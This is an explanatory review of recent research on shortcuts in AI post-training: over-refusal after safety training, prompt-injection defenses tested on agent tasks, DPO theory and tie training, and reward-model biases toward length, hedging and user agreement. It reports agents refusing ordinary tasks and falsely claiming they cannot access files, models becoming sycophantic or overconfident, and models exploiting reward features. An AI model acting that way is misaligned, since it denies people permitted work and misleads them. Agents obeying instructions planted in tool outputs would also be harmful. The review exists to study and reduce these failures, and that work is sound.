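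Most of these results come from single training runs, but Liu and colleagues repeated the SFT comparison three times on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. The remedy reduced the average refusal rate on harmless requests from 34.1% to 27.9%. This gain is modest, but a greater willingness to answer everything wouldn't explain it, because the model blocked about 85% of harmful requests with or without the remedy.

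Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only two kinds of shortcut and may have missed others, such as the position of text or the style of a response. Picking a fixed number of high-scoring tokens is also crude, because a trigger may be a whole phrase or depend on context. They tested only open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### When training against injected instructions damages ordinary tasks

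Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a file search or a banking service. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in something an agent reads, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Developers train models to resist these instructions, and *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested whether that training makes agents worse at ordinary tasks.

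Li and Zhao compared three defenses against instructions planted in outside text. StruQ uses SFT with markers that separate instructions from outside text. SecAlign uses DPO on pairs in which the preferred response ignores the planted instruction. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign, built on Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had up to ten steps to complete each of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Li and Zhao added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs, chosen at random. The controls were models without the defense training.

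| Model | Valid first action | First step refused | First action malformed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B with StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.9% | 0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B with StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
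| Mistral 7B with SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 1.0% |

Li and Zhao attribute the damage to shortcuts. The attack-like phrases can't explain failures at the first step, because the model had not yet read any tool output, but the cue could be in the prompt. In one example, a SecAlign model with file tools refused to look for a quarterly report and claimed it couldn't access files. It may have learned to associate a list of tools with refusal, but Li and Zhao did not vary the prompt to test this.

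StruQ's failures look more like a loss of ability, since most were malformed actions rather than refusals. Li and Zhao removed StruQ's markers before interpreting each action and checked the invalid outputs by hand, so the markers alone don't seem to explain the failures. They would also have needed a copy of each model trained for equally long on similar data without attacks to distinguish a shortcut from general damage.

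The completion rates may also include tasks that the model finished incorrectly. For every model, the share of tasks completed and the share that ran out of steps add up to 100%. This would mean that no model ever finished with a wrong answer, which is unlikely for models of this size. Counting wrong answers as completions could help explain how Llama 3 with StruQ completed 80.4% of tasks after failing the first step in 77% of them.

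A second test gives more direct evidence of a word shortcut. It includes 61 harmless technical passages with words such as "override" and "bypass". The original Llama 3 refused none of them, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 43, and Llama 3 with SecAlign refused 15, of which 14 were about security. But Li and Zhao looked for passages that the original models handled and the defended ones refused, so the selection contributed to the difference. They likewise chose 160 of the 289 attacks in this test because an original model had refused them and a defended one had not. They say the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not how often.

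Meta SecAlign's results suggest that training a model against prompt injections doesn't have to make it worse at ordinary tasks. It took a valid first action nearly as often as the undefended Llama 3 8B and completed almost as many tasks, although a comparison with its starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, would have been fairer. On a broader set of 1,000 prompts, it refused only 0.2% of the harmless ones, but it also refused fewer of the attacks than its starting model did (68.0% compared with 79.6%).

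## Preference pairs, correlated features and training on ties

SecAlign and many other post-training methods use DPO, which learns from any difference between the preferred and rejected responses, often including their length. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), DPO on pairs labeled by three ordinary reward models lengthened the answers of Google's Gemma 2 by 16% to 26%.

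In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) use a simplified version of DPO to calculate how much a spurious feature will influence the trained model. They propose adding ties to the training data as a remedy. *Selective Tie Learning*, the source of the reliance measure in the section on planted cues, is a follow-up to this work.

### The DPO loss and an approximate solution

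For a prompt with a preferred response A and a rejected response B, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))].

As before, π is the trained model's probability, π₀ is the starting model's, and β is a constant. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns m into a number between 0 and 1. Before training, m is 0 for every pair and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising m, which means making A more likely relative to B than it was at the start.

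Moya and colleagues assume that a response's log-probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features, such as its accuracy and length, and that training changes only the weights. For any pair, m is then β × w·d, where d is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's, and w is the change in the weights. This turns DPO into a logistic regression that predicts the preferred response from the feature differences.

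There is usually no exact formula for the weights that minimize this loss, so they use an approximation for small m. Each pair pulls the weights by β(1 − σ(m))d, and when m is small, 1 − σ(m) is close to 1/2 − m/4. Averaging the pull over all pairs and setting it to zero gives

w = (2/β) Σ⁻¹μ.

Here μ is the average of d. The matrix Σ contains the average squared difference in each feature and the average product of the differences in each pair of features. The approximation of σ is accurate to within 0.02 when m is between −1 and 1.

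Suppose the features are quality, which is core, and length, which is spurious. The preferred response is on average 0.5 units better and 0.4 units longer. The average squared difference is 1 for both features, and the average product of the two differences, the cross term, is 0.6. In units of 2/β, the solution is

core weight = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.41

spurious weight = (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.16.

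The trained model will therefore favor the longer of two equally good responses more than it did before.

### Mean bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues identify two sources of weight on a spurious feature. Mean bias occurs when preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average. Leakage occurs when differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in a core feature, so the cross term is not zero. In the table's example, only these two quantities vary.

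| Average length difference | Cross term | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |

The model learns to favor long responses with mean bias alone but short ones with leakage alone, even though length and quality are positively correlated in the data. The leakage result is surprising because Moya and colleagues describe leakage as weight intended for core features ending up on spurious ones, which suggests that length would get a positive weight.

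Differences in quality explain the negative weight on length. If a response that is one unit better is typically 0.6 units longer, then preferred responses that are 0.5 units better than the rejected ones should be about 0.3 units longer. If they are not longer, the preferences must penalize length.

The spurious weight therefore depends on the part of the length difference that quality does not explain. In the original example, this part is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 units, and dividing it by 0.64 gives the spurious weight of 0.16. Mean bias contributes 0.63 to this weight and leakage contributes −0.47, so the two partly cancel.

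### Why more data from the same source does not help

μ and Σ are properties of the data source. A larger sample gives more precise estimates of them, so the spurious weight settles closer to 0.16 rather than zero. Moya and colleagues divide the model's shortfall on new data into two parts. One comes from the limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from the difference between the training data and the new data, and adding training pairs does not remove it.

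The spurious weight does harm only if the correlation changes. In the example, the average m on the training data is about 0.53, so on average the model favors the better response by a reasonable margin. If preferred responses became 0.4 units shorter on average instead of longer, with quality unchanged, the average m would drop to 0.28. m would then probably change sign for some pairs, although the average does not show how many.

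### When the spurious weight should be zero

The main theorem is that DPO "generically" gives a spurious feature non-zero weight if there is any mean bias or leakage. The last row of the table has both, but they cancel exactly, so its spurious weight is zero. Moya and colleagues allow for such cancellations in their proof but set them aside as having measure zero, which means that values of μ and Σ picked at random would almost never produce one.

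Preference data don't come from picking μ and Σ at random, though, and unbiased annotators can produce exactly this cancellation. Suppose that annotators look only at quality, and that for any given quality difference, the length difference averages 0.6 times that amount. Once the quality difference is known, knowing which response they preferred doesn't help predict the length difference. If the preferred responses are 0.5 units better on average, they will be 0.3 units longer on average, and the spurious weight will be zero.

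The exact DPO loss gives the same answer under a standard assumption about annotators, the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, annotators prefer one response to another with probability σ(a × difference in quality), where a higher a means more consistent choices. Logistic regression has the lowest average loss when it predicts the true probabilities, and the simplified DPO model can do so exactly with a core weight of a/β and a spurious weight of zero. These weights are optimal however closely length and quality are correlated, as long as the correlation isn't perfect, because length adds no information about the winner once the model has the quality difference, even though it may predict the winner well by itself.

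The non-zero weight therefore comes from allowing μ and Σ to take any values, including values that annotators like these would not produce. Moya and colleagues assume that changing only a spurious feature leaves human preferences unchanged, but they don't use this assumption to restrict μ and Σ in the theorem.

They partly address the objection in their discussion, where they say that the theory does not require the Bradley-Terry model and depends only on statistics of the feature differences. This is true, but the objection remains, because labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on core features fall under the exception.

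They also simulated three cases. In one, they generated the feature differences directly, without an annotator. In another, the simulated annotator also cared about the spurious features. The formula predicted the final spurious weights well in both, though the second needed a correction for large m. But a non-zero weight is unsurprising when the data have an arbitrary bias or the annotator cares about the feature.

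In the remaining case, the annotator used only the core features. The spurious weights rose, then drifted down, and ended above the predicted value. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to m becoming too large for the approximation to hold. The downward drift is also consistent with the weights returning towards zero.

### Why spurious weights can persist anyway

This objection limits what the theorem proves, but it doesn't show that spurious weights are rare. The simplest reason a model might learn them is that annotators may prefer the longer or more agreeable of two equally good responses. In that case the spurious feature affects the labels directly, and a model that fits the labels will learn to use it.

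Training may also stop before the weight on a spurious feature has fallen back. The first update is proportional to μ, so it raises the weight on any feature that preferred responses have more of. In the example where the final spurious weight is zero, that weight initially grows 60% as fast as the core weight. Under the same approximation, with small steps, it reaches about 0.12 when the core weight is 0.30, then declines to zero as the core weight approaches 0.50. DPO runs are often short, as they were in Shuieh and colleagues' comparison.

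A model may also use length because it measures the core features imprecisely. If annotators can judge quality but the model has only a rough measure of it, length can add information about the part the model misses. The best prediction will then use length even if the annotators are completely unbiased.

This may explain the strongest evidence that more data doesn't help. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on preference pairs and tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. According to their list of settings, each core feature contained noise about as large as the variation in quality, while one spurious feature appears to have been six times the quality plus very little noise. The spurious feature was so much more accurate a measure of quality than the core ones that more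 pairs would only have confirmed the difference.

A similar test with a log-linear model is harder to interpret. The labels depended only on the core features, so the exact solution should have given the spurious features no weight, but accuracy on reversed data levelled off just below random guessing. This may be because Moya and colleagues limited the overall size of the weights. A model that can't make its core weights large enough can reduce its loss by also using correlated features.

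### How training on ties works

To build a tie, a researcher finds or writes two equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, and randomly labels one as preferred. The tie goes into the training data like any other pair, and the DPO loss function stays the same.

Random labels on ties penalize a model, on average, for favoring either response. If m is 1 for a tie, the loss is 0.31 when the random label agrees with the model and 1.31 when it disagrees, for an average of 0.81. If m is 0, the loss is 0.69 either way. Training therefore pushes m towards zero. Since the core features are equal, training can only do this in the simplified model by changing the spurious weights.

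Suppose half of the training pairs in the original example are ties, with an average squared length difference of 1. The random labels make the average difference among ties zero, so μ is halved to (0.5 × 0.5, 0.5 × 0.4) = (0.25, 0.20). The average squared quality difference falls to 0.5 and the cross term to 0.3, because the ties contribute nothing to either, while the average squared length difference stays at 1. The solution becomes

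core weight = (0.25 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.46

spurious weight = (0.20 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.06.

Adding ties reduces the spurious weight by about 60% and moves the core weight closer to 0.50, the value it would have if quality were the model's only input. If the length correlation then reversed, the average m would drop from 0.51 to 0.41 with ties and from 0.53 to 0.28 without them.

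With one core and one spurious feature, ties always reduce the spurious weight. When there are several of each, Moya and colleagues' guarantee depends on an extra condition about how the features are related. Their formula for the simplest case limits the remaining spurious weight to

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

of its original size. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, λ is the average squared spurious difference in those pairs and s is the same quantity for the ties. Ties with a larger spurious difference therefore have a larger effect. In simulations with s five times λ, the measured reductions matched this formula.

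The neural network also improved when ties made up 25% of its training data. Its accuracy on the reversed test rose from about 25% to about 70%, and its accuracy on data like the training set did not fall.

### What counts as a tie

The two responses in a tie can differ slightly in quality. Moya and colleagues also tested pairs with small core differences and large spurious ones, and training on these pairs still reduced the spurious weights. The labels have to be balanced, because if the longer response won every tie, the model would learn to favor length.

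A harder problem is judging when two responses are equally good. If the judge overvalues length, the longer response in an apparent tie tends to be slightly worse. Training the model to treat the two alike preserves some of the judge's bias. Tie training can correct a model that relies on length more than a careful judge would, but it can't make the model better than the judge.

An alternative is to collect pairs in which the better response is also the shorter one. Each such pair would probably reduce reliance on length more than a tie would, but collecting them requires knowing that length is the problem. Ties may also reduce reliance on features that nobody has identified, as long as the tied responses differ in them. This could be a considerable advantage, but experiments in which the researchers chose the spurious features are limited evidence for it.

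Moya and colleagues suggest three ways to build ties. If developers know the spurious feature, they can edit it directly. If they only have suspicions, they can rewrite responses to vary length, style or formatting while keeping the content. If they have no idea, they can combine responses across different prompts to produce tie-like pairs that vary in many ways. The theory doesn't provide a way to ensure that any of these methods keeps quality equal.

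Features may also be less uniform in real data than in the theory. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for updating a model's factual knowledge, uses the same framework, with the fact as the core feature and style as the spurious one. Its training data mix multiple-choice and free-text answers, which differ in template and typical length, so a single measure of style may not describe both.

### Hotels with misleading street numbers

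Moya and colleagues built a hotel recommendation dataset to test training on ties with a language model. Each prompt describes a traveler's needs and two hotels, and the model has to choose the better hotel. A hotel's true value depends on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. The spurious features are its street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees.

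In the training data, the researchers calculated each hotel's spurious features from its true value, so better hotels had systematically different street numbers, newer buildings and larger lobbies. The shortcut is very easy to use because the model can estimate a hotel's value from any one of these features, instead of weighing several relevant features according to the traveler's needs.

They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO for one pass through the data, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They trained one version on only ordinary pairs. For another, they added ties between hotels of nearly equal value, randomly giving one hotel the highest values of the spurious features and the other the lowest. For a third, they added ties between hotels that differed little in those features. In the tests, the correlation was unchanged, absent ("suppressed") or reversed.

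| Training data | Same correlation | Suppressed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Without ties, accuracy fell by 28 points to 64% when the correlation reversed. That is still better than guessing, and a model that used only the spurious features would have been wrong nearly every time. So the model had learned something about which hotels were better and was combining it with the spurious features.

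Training with high-contrast ties recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on familiar data. The models trained with ties had more training data in total, which could have helped by itself. But models trained with high-contrast ties scored 10 points higher on the reversed test than those trained with low-contrast ties, so the spurious difference within each tie mattered.

Oddly, with high-contrast ties, the model did better when the correlation reversed than when it disappeared. If the only remaining problem were some reliance on the original correlation, the reversed test should have been harder. Reversed items may be easier for this model because, like the ties, they pair a hotel that is high on all the spurious features with one that is low on all of them. The features probably varied more independently on the suppressed test, which may have been less familiar to the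 model.

The amount of tie data is also unclear. Moya and colleagues report α = 0.3, which by the definition in their theory would mean that 70% of the training pairs were ties, but elsewhere they describe the experiment as using 30% ties.

Some of the spurious features would matter to real travelers, who may well prefer a recently renovated hotel. The researchers could treat these features as irrelevant because they defined the true value themselves. Developers working with natural preferences would first have to decide which features should count. Moya and colleagues call testing on natural preference data an important next step.

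### Selecting the most useful ties

Training on a tie barely changes a model's weights if the model already has no preference between the two responses, because m is then near zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues try to find the ties that matter most, so that developers can train on fewer ties.

They build each candidate tie from an ordinary preference pair. They edit the preferred response in a known way that changes its spurious features but not its core features, such as removing every emoji. The original and edited versions form the tie. They then train a model on the ordinary pairs, score all the candidate ties with it, and select a fixed number. Finally, they train a new model from the same starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

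The most precise score estimates how much adding a tie would change the model's overall spurious reliance, measured by the average squared m on a separate set of ties. The estimate accounts for how DPO readjusts the other weights when one changes. Because of these adjustments, adding some ties can increase spurious reliance. In a log-linear simulation, the estimates had the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

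A score that uses only the size of m takes less compute. To calculate it, the researchers run the trained and starting models on both responses, without calculating gradients. If the spurious differences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, choosing the ties where m has the largest absolute value is the best rule on average among rules that use only m. These ties change the weights more, and the change is more likely to be in a useful direction.

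Moya and colleagues tested both scores on a version of the hotel task and on a safety task. In the safety task, the preferred response was always the safe one. It usually contained more of a certain emoji than the other response during training, but fewer in the reversed test. The table shows accuracy on the reversed tests after adding 500 ties.

| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest m |
|---|---|---|
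| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Training on the 300 ties with the largest m worked better than training on 750 random ties on hotels, and 500 were enough to do so on emojis. The score that takes more compute did about as well as m on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis, so there was little reason to use it here. The advantage over random choice narrowed as the selection grew to include most of the candidates, because both methods were then using mostly the same ties.

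The emoji result, 68.4% accuracy, is still poor in absolute terms. The model favored the unsafe response in nearly a third of the reversed pairs, even though the edit removed the feature that was misleading it.

The method also takes more work than the number of selected ties suggests, because it requires an extra training run and a full pool of candidate ties to choose from. It saves training time but doesn't reduce the work of building ties. Where people have to check that tied responses are equally good, scoring the candidates first and checking only the selected ones might help.

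That check could be especially important with natural data. A large m can mean that the model relies heavily on a spurious feature, or that the edit made the response worse and the model is responding to the drop in quality. Choosing the largest values would then favor failed edits, and training on them would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. The hotel and emoji edits carry little risk of this because the researchers controlled the features being changed. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that using the method on natural data will require edits that preserve quality and a principled way to decide how many ties to use.

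### When the misleading information is in the prompt

Ties compare two responses to the same prompt, so they suit spurious features of the response, such as length. A spurious feature can also be in the prompt, but in the simplified model a prompt feature by itself cancels out of d because both responses share it. It can affect training only in combination with a feature of the response, as when the prompt describes a teacher as experienced and the response gives that teacher a high rating.

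Researchers have studied this problem with models that rate the quality of teaching from transcripts of US school lessons that experts had already scored. They added seven kinds of irrelevant information to the prompts, such as the teacher's experience, education or demographic identity, or a framing that invited the model to agree with the user. These additions shifted the ratings of the seven models tested, which included leading commercial ones, by up to 1.48 points on a 7-point scale. Larger models' ratings sometimes shifted more than those of smaller models, even when the larger models were more accurate overall.

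Prompt changes and ordinary DPO training were both largely insufficient. This fits the simplified model, in which preference pairs reduce reliance on a feature only if they contain evidence against using it. A pair that favors an accurate rating over an inaccurate one doesn't necessarily show that the rating should stay the same when the teacher's background changes.

In April 2026, the researchers published an alternative, Debiasing-DPO, which is self-supervised, so it doesn't need people to label its training examples. Across four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, it reduced the bias by 84% and improved accuracy by 52% on average. These models are small, and larger ones were sometimes more sensitive to the added information, so the same reduction may not carry over to them.

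## Reward models that score length, format and agreement

In RLHF, the reward model usually learns from preference pairs with the loss

loss = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred))),

where r is the score it gives a response. A score difference of d amounts to a prediction that people will prefer the higher-scoring response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher. This is a small difference, and it describes the people's choices accurately.

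The skew grows when a language model trains to earn high scores. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best possible trained model under this penalty:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of response y, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the longer and shorter answers were equally likely at the start, the longer one ends up e^(0.20/β) times as likely as the shorter one. The model then gives the longer answer 88% of the time with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.05. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum.

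The preference for long responses is the best-known example. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues documented it for RLHF in *A Long Way to Go* (2024), and Park, Rafailov and colleagues documented it for DPO the same year. Researchers responded with length penalties, reward models that estimate length and quality separately, and leaderboards that adjust for length. Developers of newer reward models also curated their training data to remove the preference.

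### Testing with matched responses

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure whether they rank good responses above bad ones. Each item in RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark, has a prompt, a good response and one or more worse ones. A high score doesn't show why the model ranked the good responses higher, and a model that gives longer responses higher scores will be correct whenever the good response is also the longest. The benchmark RM-Bench reports an accuracy figure that controls for style.

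A more direct test compares responses with the same content in different styles. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built such tests for five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three are from Skywork's second series, one is from Ai2, and the fifth is an older model from 2023 based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. On RewardBench 2, Skywork's Llama model scored 89.4%, the highest of the five, and the DeBERTa model scored 26.4%.

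One kind of matched pair tests whether a reward model penalizes expressions of uncertainty. For a question about the capital of Australia, the plain response might be "The answer is Canberra" and the hedged one "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra." A wrong answer, such as Sydney, also comes in both forms. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that can identify the correct answer should score the plain correct response highest, followed by the hedged correct one, the hedged wrong one and the plain wrong one.

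The length test used school maths problems, because a solution can be padded without changing its answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then a padded version of the correct one, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column shows the effect of a correction described below.

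| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was padded. A test with only padded correct solutions would have made it look like the best of the five models.

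The four newer models erred in the other direction. Padding a correct solution made them 8 to 25 points less likely to choose it over a wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the preference for length. A small model wrote the padded versions, and any mistakes it introduced may also explain some of the drop.

The test also leaves out padded incorrect solutions. Comparing these with concise correct ones would show how often length makes a reward model choose a wrong answer, which is the usual worry about length bias.

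### Removing a bias from the activations

Fein and colleagues call their correction mechanistic reward shaping. It changes the internal activations from which the reward model calculates its score, so it needs no retraining. For length, they average the activations for padded solutions, subtract the average for concise ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents padding. For each new response with activations h, they then calculate

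h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

and the reward model scores h′ instead of h. With α = 1, the correction removes everything along that direction.

The correction narrowed the gap between concise and padded solutions in all five models, although the improvement for Skywork's Llama model was not statistically significant. It barely changed the newer models' accuracy on concise solutions. DeBERTa lost its preference for length and scored close to chance on both versions.

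Best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one, is a better guide to practical value. With 64 solutions to each maths problem, the correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points, so the correction did them no harm in this test but brought little benefit.

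The bias against hedging was stronger. Hedging a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the correction reduced this loss to about zero. On maths questions, Skywork's Llama model scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one 0.7% of the time before the correction and 60.2% of the time after it.

However, the correction also weakened a preference that the ideal ranking requires. On maths questions it could answer, the same model had always scored the plain correct response above the hedged one, but after the correction it did so only 59.9% of the time.

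A related test added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model, probably because the direction that Fein and colleagues removed also carried real information about correctness. Removing half of the direction (α = 0.5) left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

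Position bias was harder to remove from some models. When the answer options were listed in running text, DeBERTa favored the last option and the newer models favored the first. Skywork's Llama model was 24.3 points more accurate on maths when the correct option came first than when it came last, and the correction reduced this gap only to 19.1 points.

The corrections for length, position and hedging, whether applied separately or together, lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point. But the average includes DeBERTa, whose accuracy was already low. Among the newer models, the largest loss was 1.9 points, for Ai2's model after the length correction.

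### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer from the user to each question and checked whether the reward model favored it. They used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so that favoring a wrong suggestion would mean the suggestion had changed a correct choice. On other questions, the reward model might have favored the same wrong answer anyway. Following the user may also be reasonable when the reward model can't tell which answer is right, because the user's opinion is evidence.

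| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The last column should be 100%, because the reward models had already chosen these answers without help. DeBERTa's 60.2% suggests that the filter works poorly for weak models. Many of its original correct choices were probably lucky, so any change to the prompt could have altered them. Filtering also left each reward model with a different set of questions, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

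Removing a direction for agreement did not solve the problem, because it also reduced useful agreement. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it lowered the Ai2 model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. On questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with right suggestions fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. On maths questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

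Fein and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from a reward model's activations whether it was agreeing with a right suggestion or a wrong one. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models. The two kinds of agreement therefore look similar in the activations, and no single direction cleanly separates them.

They put sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models in the same difficult category. Across 4,800 responses, all five reward models gave higher scores to text that was unusually typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on hedging because the responses also differed in content, so the text that resembled Qwen's may have been better.

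### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *One Bias After Another*, tested how correcting a reward for length affects the language model trained on it. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B for 600 steps with Skywork's Llama reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and trained four models at each setting. The table compares the averages with no penalty and with the 8-point penalty.

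| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence predicts correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the models became more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which training stops exploiting one spurious feature and starts exploiting a related one. Accuracy on MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice questions would have missed these problems. Sycophancy did not change significantly either.

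Models trained without the penalty kept their original confidence and accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. Hedging probably links length to confidence, because hedges add words and the penalty therefore lowers the reward for them. Fein and colleagues found that this reward model already scored hedged answers much lower than plain ones.

It is less clear that substitution explains the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points. Shorter responses may have left the model less room to work out an answer, which would lower accuracy even if its confidence stayed the same. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty in advance instead of fitting it to the reward model's measured bias. The reward model already gave padded maths solutions lower scores, so a smaller correction might have done less harm.

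### Why a benchmark can miss the damage

A reward-model benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, but a language model trained on the reward writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this difference matters, using a reward that is the sum of length, a second spurious feature and true quality. The correction removes length from the sum. If the features of the starting model's responses follow a bell-shaped distribution, removing length changes the average quality after training by

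−cov(length, quality) / β,

where the covariance measures how length and quality vary together in the starting model's responses. It is positive if longer responses tend to be better, and in that case the correction lowers quality. If longer responses tend to be worse, the same correction raises quality. The corrected reward model gets the same benchmark score either way, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response.

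Removing the reward for length changes the second spurious feature by −cov(length, second feature)/β. If longer responses are usually less confident, the trained model therefore becomes more confident, which matches the direction of the GRPO result.

The formal definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the second spurious feature becomes weaker. A developer would want to know about the loss of quality, but it would be misleading to say that training had started to exploit the second feature.

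Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed improvement in the trained model's responses but tracked too few other biases. They recommend testing a corrected reward with at least two starting models, through best-of-N selection or training, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy each time.

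### When length reflects quality

Length is not always spurious, which is one objection to correcting for it. A longer answer may include a necessary step, a useful example or a caveat. Under the formula above, the correction lowers quality whenever the starting model's longer responses tend to be better. The drop in TriviaQA accuracy may be an example.

Length can also be related to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor responses that tell users they were right, although this effect did not appear in the GRPO experiment.

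Some losses blamed on removing useful information may come from a badly fitted correction. A method published by Huang and colleagues in 2025 estimates how reward varies with length across many prompts and subtracts that trend. On a set of open-ended prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all the prompts were pooled. But using a reward model to select the best of 64 responses involves comparing responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average correlation grew slightly in size after the correction, from 0.10 to 0.116.

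The same method reduced the Ai2 model's best-of-64 accuracy on maths from 71.5% to 67.9%. This drop does not clearly support the objection, because the reward model had almost no preference for length on these problems to begin with. Its correlation with length rose from 0.03 to 0.15 after the correction, so the method had introduced a preference for longer solutions.

Fein and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by defining length bias with correctness held fixed. Scores may still correlate with length overall, but padding should not make a reward model choose a wrong answer over a right one. This definition works for maths but is harder to apply to advice or essays, where adding words usually adds content and there is no definitive answer to check against.

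### Rewards built from a written rubric

Ordinary reward models output a single score, so researchers have to infer which features affect it. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the reward from a list of behaviors that a person can read and adjust. The list comes from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, a long document about how the model should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the document into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and the experiments used 89 of them.

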